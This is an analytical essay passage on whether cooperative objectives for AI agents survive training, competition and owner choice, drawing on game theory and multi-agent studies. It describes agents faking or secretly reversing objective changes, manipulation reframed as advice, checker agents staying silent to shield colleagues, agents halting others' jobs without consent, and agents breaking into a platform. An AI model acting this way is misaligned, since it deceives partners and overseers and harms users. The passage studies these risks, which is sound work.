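This resembles an act-based term combined with foresight. An agent that received a bonus of 1 for every cooperative act over its lifetime would use the trick if it led to enough cooperative acts later. But a designer could prevent this by discounting later bonuses. With a discount factor of 0.4, all later bonuses together are worth at most 0.4/(1 − 0.4), or 2/3, which is less than the bonus for one cooperative act now. Grietzer concedes in footnotes that any policy can be rewritten as a utility function and that this kind of reasoning may still count as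 maximizing expected utility, though with an unnatural-looking function.

Discounting has an advantage over Grietzer's formula because it gives the agent consistent plans. Under the formula, a trick planned for tomorrow counts today only as part of the future total, so the agent may want the trick to happen but refuse to carry it out when tomorrow comes. It might therefore arrange today for someone else to do it, unless the arrangement itself is rated uncooperative.

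Grietzer's more distinctive claim is that a value can last only if its practice meets what Grietzer calls a material efficacy condition. Under normal circumstances, the best acts by the practice's own standard must also be roughly the best way, within the practice, to produce more such acts. Reinforcement then strengthens the value instead of wearing it away. By contrast, if a government promotes democracy through a secret police force, the force may come to distort the government's aims.

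Whether cooperation meets this condition depends on the partners. In the repeated running game, cooperating with a partner that copies the agent's last move leads to more cooperation, while cooperating with one that always defects does not. A commenter on *Aligning to Virtues*, a post that describes virtues as traits that govern cooperation between agents, raises the same concern about defectors. One answer is to define the practice so that refusing to be exploited counts as cooperative, but someone then has to decide when a refusal is justified.

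### Whether it can be trained

Grietzer suggests training with a reward model, probably based on a language model, that rates how well each act fits the value, with a limit on the total reward. The essay sets four conditions for this to work. In the case of cooperation, they would be:

1. Rewarding some cooperative acts makes the agent more cooperative in new situations.
2. Cooperative acts build up resources, such as trust and reputation, that make up for the power the agent could have gained in other ways.
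3. The agent can always become more capable without becoming less cooperative.
4. The trained model can serve as the basis for a better judge of cooperation, and the designer can repeat the process.

Even if these conditions hold, training might produce an ordinary preference for cooperative acts instead of the two-part structure. In an earlier post, *Some Thoughts on Virtue Ethics for AIs*, Grietzer was agnostic about whether standard reinforcement would produce that structure, and thought the structure might require a more sophisticated reward or some feature of human minds and environments. A funding proposal, *virtue ethical rationality and training dynamics*, outlines three to four months of work to begin testing the claims and turning them into guidelines for training language models. So far the case rests on argument and analogies with human practices.

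One commenter on the earlier post objected that the definition would be circular. Grietzer replied that each act is rated first, and the two utility functions then use that rating. This answers the objection if the rating does not depend on the future. But according to the essay in The Gradient, mathematical work is excellent partly because it tends to lead to more excellent work, so the rating of one act depends on the ratings of later ones. Such a loop can still have a solution if each step adds less than the one before, as it did for agents that care about each other's total utility.

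A more serious doubt is whether a concept such as "cooperatively" can restrain a capable planner. Byrnes (2026) raises this problem for the concept of manipulation in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. People who become good at influencing others tend to call it inspiration or leadership. Byrnes expects that an AI system that wanted to avoid manipulation, but also had another goal, would gradually start manipulating people and regard this as helpful advice. A commenter on *Aligning to Virtues* similarly warns that an agent committed to virtue can reframe aggression as justice by deciding that its opponent broke a promise first.

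Limiting the weight on future cooperation does not prevent this, because the agent misjudges how cooperative its present act is. An agent that has come to see a threat as "encouraging a partner to contribute" will rate the threat as highly cooperative. The designer could have a separate judge do the rating, but the agent could then learn to exploit the judge's errors, as it could with any learned judge.

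## What training, competition and owners do to cooperative objectives

A designer who makes an agent value cooperation doesn't control what happens to the agent afterwards. Owners can replace it with one that earns more, later training can change what it values, and a capable agent might rewrite its own objective.

### Visible and hidden preferences

Economists have asked a similar question about people. If people with higher material payoffs have more children or more imitators, a preference that lowers its holder's payoff ought to disappear. Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari showed in 1992 that it may not. Alger and Weibull (2018), in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, describe their approach, which has four steps:

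1. Each agent has preferences, which may differ from its material payoffs.
2. Agents meet at random, and each does what its preferences favour, given what it knows about the other.
3. Their acts determine their material payoffs.
4. Preferences whose holders earn more on average become more common.

In the running game, suppose a share s of agents have a bonus of 2 for mutual cooperation and the rest are selfish. If agents can see one another's preferences, two agents with the bonus can cooperate and get 3 each, while both agents in any other pair defect and get 1 each. An agent with the bonus then averages 3s + (1 − s) = 1 + 2s, and a selfish agent gets 1.

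If preferences are hidden, an agent with the bonus has to treat everyone alike, and it cooperates only if s is above 1/2. When it cooperates, it averages 3s, while a selfish agent averages 4s + (1 − s) = 1 + 3s, which is always 1 more.

| Share with the bonus | Visible: with bonus | Visible: selfish | Hidden: with bonus | Hidden: selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 1 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
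| 80% | 2.6 | 1 | 2.4 | 3.4 |

The bonus can spread from any starting share when it is visible. If it is hidden, the share of agents with it falls to one half, and those agents then start to defect. Every agent then gets a payoff of 1, so selection no longer acts against the bonus, but the bonus no longer produces any cooperation.

Alger and Weibull report that this pattern is general. When preferences are hidden and agents meet at random in a very large population, self-interest is stable against any preference that leads to different behaviour, but when preferences are visible, some other preference can displace it in almost every game. Gauthier's argument also relied on visibility, since his constrained maximizers had to recognize one another. But visibility helps only agents that treat partners differently depending on their preferences. An agent with a welfare weight above 1/4 cooperates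 with everyone, so selfish agents earn 1 more than it does whether or not they can see its preferences.

Preferences visible to other players can spread even when they are unkind. In one of Alger and Weibull's examples, two players each choose to fight or yield. Each gets −1 if both fight and 2 if both yield. If only one fights, the fighter gets 4 and the other gets 0. If a selfish player can see that its partner will always fight, it does best to yield. Committed fighters therefore spread until they make up 10/13 of the population. Both types then average about 0.15, compared with 0.67 in a population of only selfish players.

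A model by Helmut Bester and Werner Güth, which Alger and Weibull also discuss, predicts how much concern for others will survive. Two players each choose an effort level, and a player that chooses x when its partner chooses y gets (b − x)x + cxy. If c is positive, each player's effort makes the other's more productive. When the players can see each other's preferences, the welfare weight that survives is c/2, or 0.25 if c is 0.5. The altruist gains because its partner, even a selfish one, sees that the altruist will work hard and so works harder too. If c is negative, the surviving weight is also negative, so selection favours spite.

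Agents might also fake their preferences. *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (2019) finds that, under mild assumptions, an efficient outcome is stable if and only if the gain from deviating alone is smaller than the effective cost of deception. In the running game, a selfish agent that passes for a cooperator gets 4 instead of 3, so cooperation is stable only if the effective cost of deception is more than 1. This cost may be low for AI agents, because an owner can publish one system prompt and run another.

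*Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) shows that even when agents can choose their partners, selfish preferences and efficient preferences can each fail to prevail. Selection may also favour agents with no preferences at all. According to *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, if complex strategies are penalized and agents play only one game, selection favours a simple fixed act. Across many games, having a separate rule for each is heavily penalized, and a general concern for others can survive. This is a reason to train cooperative agents on varied games, since an agent trained on only one can do equally well by memorizing a fixed act.

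### What owners will deploy

Owners do most of the selection among AI agents. If agents' objectives are hidden, owners choosing between an agent that always cooperates and one that always defects face the same payoffs as in the running game, so each does better with the defector. If objectives are visible and an agent cooperates only with its own kind, its owner gets 3 when the other owner deploys the same kind of agent and 1 otherwise. Deploying a defector always brings 1, so the owner loses nothing by choosing the cooperative agent.

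A company that supplies many of the agents has a different incentive. Suppose it supplies a share m of them, agents meet at random, and everyone else's agents defect. The company's customers get 3m on average if its agents cooperate with everyone, and 1 if they defect. Cooperation is therefore better for its customers as a group when m is above 1/3, even if nobody can see the agents' objectives. Conitzer points out that whoever designs an algorithm for many agents has a strong power of commitment and might as well use it. Each customer would still gain 1 by switching to a defector, so the company has to stop customers from changing the objective.

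Buyers may refuse a cooperative product. Conitzer's example is a self-driving car that gives its passengers' safety no priority over other people's. Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan argued in 2016 that people would be unlikely to buy such a car, so cars that put their passengers first might prevent more deaths overall because more people would use them.

Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose ordinary cars cause 100 deaths a year per million cars, selfish self-driving cars 20 and altruistic ones 10. If 60 percent of drivers would buy the selfish car, deaths fall to 52 per million cars. If only 30 percent would buy the altruistic one, deaths fall to 73. The altruistic car saves more lives only if more than 53 percent of drivers buy it.

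The argument depends on the car being much safer than what it replaces, whether or not it puts its passengers first. A selfish agent in the running game has no such advantage, so wider use of it only increases defection. Conitzer also notes that a car doesn't have to be selfish in every respect. It could put its passengers first in an emergency and still share all its data with other cars.

In their study of hundreds of agents, Willis and colleagues simulated owners who copy one another. They told three small models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) to be either collective or selfish, then had them write strategies for three games and turn each strategy into a program. In the public goods game, players decide whether to contribute to a shared fund. In the collective risk game, at least half the players must contribute to avert a disaster. In the common resource game,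 players harvest a stock that regrows.

Each of 512 simulated users started with a model and an attitude. After every four games, each user compared results with a randomly chosen user and was more likely to copy that user's setup if that setup had earned more. The table shows averages from the last 100 of 2,000 generations, with welfare scaled from the worst possible total to the best.

| Game | Groups of 4: collective users | Groups of 4: welfare | Groups of 64: collective users | Groups of 64: welfare |
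|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Group size matters partly because a player loses more by contributing in a larger group. In the public goods game, a player who contributes 1 gets back 0.5 in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Small groups are also more likely to consist entirely of collective users, whose success others then copy. If half the users are collective, one in 16 groups of four will be entirely collective, but practically no group of 64 will be.

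The agents were anonymous and saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round, so the results for large groups fit the theory of hidden preferences. Owners in the simulation chose their agents' instructions, and no model's trained objective changed. The simulation also assumes that owners care only about payoffs and can switch products freely. Owners who value cooperation itself, or who rarely switch, would slow the decline. In *CoopEval*, by contrast, selection favoured cooperation once contracts, mediators or repeated play made it advantageous.

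### Agents that rewrite their own objectives

A capable agent might change its own objective to become a more attractive partner. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* that a rational agent would do this only if it expected the change to advance its current objective. Such a change usually helps only if the agent cares how others will treat it and they can at least partly observe its objective.

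A selfish agent may do better by its old objective if it first comes to value cooperation, as in MacIntosh's account of revising preferences. If its partner can read its objective and cooperates only with agents that value cooperation, the change raises its payoff from 1 to 3. Planning to cooperate while keeping the selfish objective would not work, because the partner would still see that objective and refuse to cooperate.

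Miller and colleagues add that such an agent would do better still if it could merely pretend to change. If the partner detects a pretence with probability d and then defects, pretending is worth 4 − 3d in the running game, so it beats a real change whenever d is below 1/3. An agent could also change sincerely but hide a program that later restores its old objective. Once changed, it would no longer want the old objective restored, so it might use resources to search its own code for traps its earlier self had left.

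Reputation is also less useful when agents can rewrite themselves. An agent that breaks a promise can regain trust by adopting a strong aversion to breaking promises. This means it has less to lose from breaking one, and others have less reason to rely on its record.

Agents that merge their objectives to build trust can also end up opposing their original goals. In one of Miller and colleagues' examples, an agent that wants paperclips and one that wants thumbtacks both adopt an objective that values the two equally. A powerful third agent, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, then threatens war unless they adopt its objective. By the merged objective, the extra thumbtacks may be worth more than all the lost paperclips, so both accept. The paperclip agent now opposes its original goal, although it agreed to each change. It could have prevented this by refusing any later change that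 its original objective would rank as worse, but its partner might then trust it less.

These arguments are theoretical, and they don't imply that agents would always become more cooperative. For example, an agent dividing 100 with another could make itself refuse any share below 80. Most partners would give in, but two such agents would get nothing. As with the committed fighters, others reward a commitment when accommodating it is their best option.

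### Later training

*COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) studied how ordinary training changes cooperation. It compared three versions of small open-weight language models from seven families: the base model, trained only to predict text; a version fine-tuned on example responses; and a version trained further on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played seven social dilemmas for 200 rounds, seeing either the last two rounds or the last 40. The first row of the table averages six games, and the other rows give cooperation rates when the models saw the last 40 rounds.

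| | Base | Fine-tuned on examples | Trained further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change from seeing 40 rounds instead of 2 | −1.2 points | −8.1 points | −10.9 points |
| Public goods, highest return | 59.8% | 43.2% | 42.2% |
| Public goods, lowest return | 57.2% | 33.7% | 31.4% |
| Donation game, highest benefit | 54.3% | 15.9% | 11.7% |
| Donation game, lowest benefit | 54.3% | 13.4% | 8.7% |

The base models in the table may never have had a cooperative value for training to remove. In the donation game, they cooperated 54.3 percent of the time whether a donation gave the others 2.4 times what the donor gave up or only 1.1 times, which looks more like near-random choice than a value. The prompts also told the models to maximize their long-run points, so the trained versions may have been trying harder to follow this instruction. If so, they did it badly, since on average they earned fewer points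 than the base models in both games.

Liu and colleagues also gave the models identical records of past play and told them either that this was the final round or that another was 99 percent likely. In a game about sharing a resource, restraint rose from 43.9 percent in a final round to 59.0 percent when play would probably continue, so some of the restraint seems to have been a means to later payoffs. In the public goods game, contribution rates were almost the same in both conditions, at 73.7 and 73.2 percent. This could mean that the models valued contributing for its own sake, or that they failed to take the future into account.

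Training does not always reduce cooperation. In one model family that the researchers followed through seven training stages, a late stage that taught the model to follow instructions made it more cooperative, although a longer history still reduced its cooperation more than it reduced the base model's. None of this shows whether a value on cooperation that a designer has deliberately trained into a model survives further training. To find out, researchers could take models like those Tennant and colleagues trained on moral rewards, train them further on ordinary tasks, and test them again.

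### The same model in a team

Behaviour can change even when the objective doesn't. *Aligning AI Teams* compared one agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. In one task they built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program could not both catch 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings.

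The teams' programs caught fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, building a news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's gap on one task was therefore a poor predictor of its gap on the other.

Across the models, the sepsis gap averaged 24 points. It shrank to 4 when the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. Keeping to one's assigned part is in a sense cooperative, so the study provides little evidence about how much the models value cooperation. But it shows that a model working in a team can neglect a goal that it pursues when working alone.

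*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents, each serving a different user, with a single agent that served everyone, across 77 scenarios. When the users were researchers sharing a computing budget too small for all their jobs, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30 percent of the best possible value, while the single agent achieved 64 percent. Larger teams were also more passive. The share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that ever acted fell from 82 percent in teams of four to 25 percent in teams of 16.

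Much of the failure seems to come from poor coordination rather than selfish objectives. In another setting, agents placed a shared food order or booking, and one user had a special request. In at least 94 percent of cases, the request was sent to the agent that completed the order, but that agent had seen it in only 47 to 67 percent. About 46 percent of failed Opus 5 cases succeeded when rerun unchanged. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised this to 73 percent without changing any agent's objective.

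In the budget experiment, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per episode, while Opus 5 agents never did. Yet episodes with such interference usually produced more value than episodes of the same scenario without it. Opus 5's restraint would therefore score better than interference on a measure of cooperative acts, but might score worse on total welfare. Opus 5 may have held back out of respect for the other users or from caution about exceeding its authority.

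The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* argues that behaviour in simple games is weak evidence about how agents will act elsewhere. Models respond to wording, may have read about the games in training, and may act differently if they recognize a test. They may also cooperate because they are bad at pursuing goals. The foundation proposes measuring separate properties, such as whether an agent helps others when this leaves it materially worse off or keeps commitments that are to its disadvantage, and then studying how each affects group outcomes. This would help a designer who wants to know what an agent values, though altruism, for example, must still be inferred from behaviour.

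### Cooperation against outsiders

If the players in the running game are sellers, cooperating may mean keeping prices high. A welfare weight above 1/4, or an unconditional bonus above 1 for cooperating, then makes colluding the dominant strategy. A bonus above 1 given only for mutual cooperation makes collusion an equilibrium. Grim trigger can sustain collusion between selfish sellers, and the learning errors that Banchio and Mantegazza studied can produce it even if the sellers place no value on cooperation.

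Competition between owners will not reliably remove this kind of cooperation. If sellers' agents can recognize one another, those that collude earn 3 and the rest earn 1, so collusion spreads just as the visible bonus did. Miller and colleagues imagine agents that adopt parts of one another's objectives and form coalitions that fight other coalitions. Paliskara and colleagues cite a real case of harmful joint action from 2026, when OpenAI agents that shared the goal of solving a security task broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

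Safety schemes in which one agent checks another have the same weakness. Suppose a checker earns 1 for reporting a colleague's mistake, and the report costs the colleague 3. Staying silent is then the cooperative act in the running game, so a checker with a welfare weight w above 1/4 stays silent. To prevent this, the reward for reporting has to exceed 3w/(1 − w), which is about 1.3 at w = 0.3 and 3 at w = 0.5. The designer could instead have the checker count the losses of the people the mistake would harm, or use a checker that gives the other agent's reward no weight.

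Checking can also fail when nobody is protecting a colleague. *Aligning AI Teams* tried reviews by the manager, by dedicated reviewers and by the programmers themselves. None reliably made the teams as safe as the single agent, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was a written safety specification together with one agent responsible for the whole system's safety and able to change any file. In a separate task, writing consulting proposals, adding an ethics lead from outside the normal chain of delegation raised teams of Opus 4.1 agents above the single agent's ethics score.

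### Limiting cooperation to what harms nobody else

A designer who wants agents to value cooperation only when it harms no outsider could include outsiders' payoffs in the objective. Suppose each cooperative act in the running game lowers outsiders' combined payoff by h, and the agent weights its own payoff at 1 and everyone else's at 0.5. Cooperating changes its objective by −1 + 0.5(3 − h), so it cooperates only if h is below 1. This rules out the worst collusion but permits smaller harms.

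Another way is to give agents a bonus only for harmless cooperation. In a single round, an agent without the bonus defects, so harmful cooperation stops. In a repeated game, the agents may still collude out of self-interest. The designer can prevent this by subtracting a penalty p for each round in which an agent takes part in harmful cooperation. Grim trigger can then sustain collusion only if p is at most 3δ − 1, which is 1.4 when δ is 0.8. A penalty above 2 prevents this at any δ.

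Both methods need a baseline for measuring harm. Suppose customers value a product at 12 and would pay 7 if the sellers competed, but the sellers agree to charge 10. The agreement looks harmless if the baseline is having no product, because customers gain 2, but they lose 3 compared with competition. The baseline therefore has to be what would have happened had the agents acted independently, which somebody has to estimate.

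A strict ban on harm would also block some valuable cooperation. Two carmakers that share crash data might each gain 2 and save lives, while a rival loses 0.1 in sales. The designer could instead allow cooperation when the partners compensate everyone they harm. The carmakers can pay the rival 0.1, but two sellers that gain 2 each by fixing prices can't repay customers who lose 6 from those gains. Compensation requires a way to find and pay those affected, and paying rivals for every lost sale would protect them from ordinary competition.

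The limit also costs owners money, because their agents give up profitable collusion. An owner whose competitors' agents have no such limit would prefer to remove it, so a regulator or platform may have to require it of everyone.

Finally, false alarms about harm can prevent harmless cooperation. If an agent checks 20 groups of outsiders for harm, with an independent 5 percent chance of a false alarm for each, it will refuse 64 percent of harmless projects. A partner with a bonus of 2 for mutual cooperation needs to be at least 50 percent sure that the agent will cooperate, so it will defect every time, even when the agent finds no harm. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.5 percent per group cuts refusals to about 10 percent, and the partner will cooperate. The agent can also report the result of its check before either of them acts, so that the partner knows when to cooperate.
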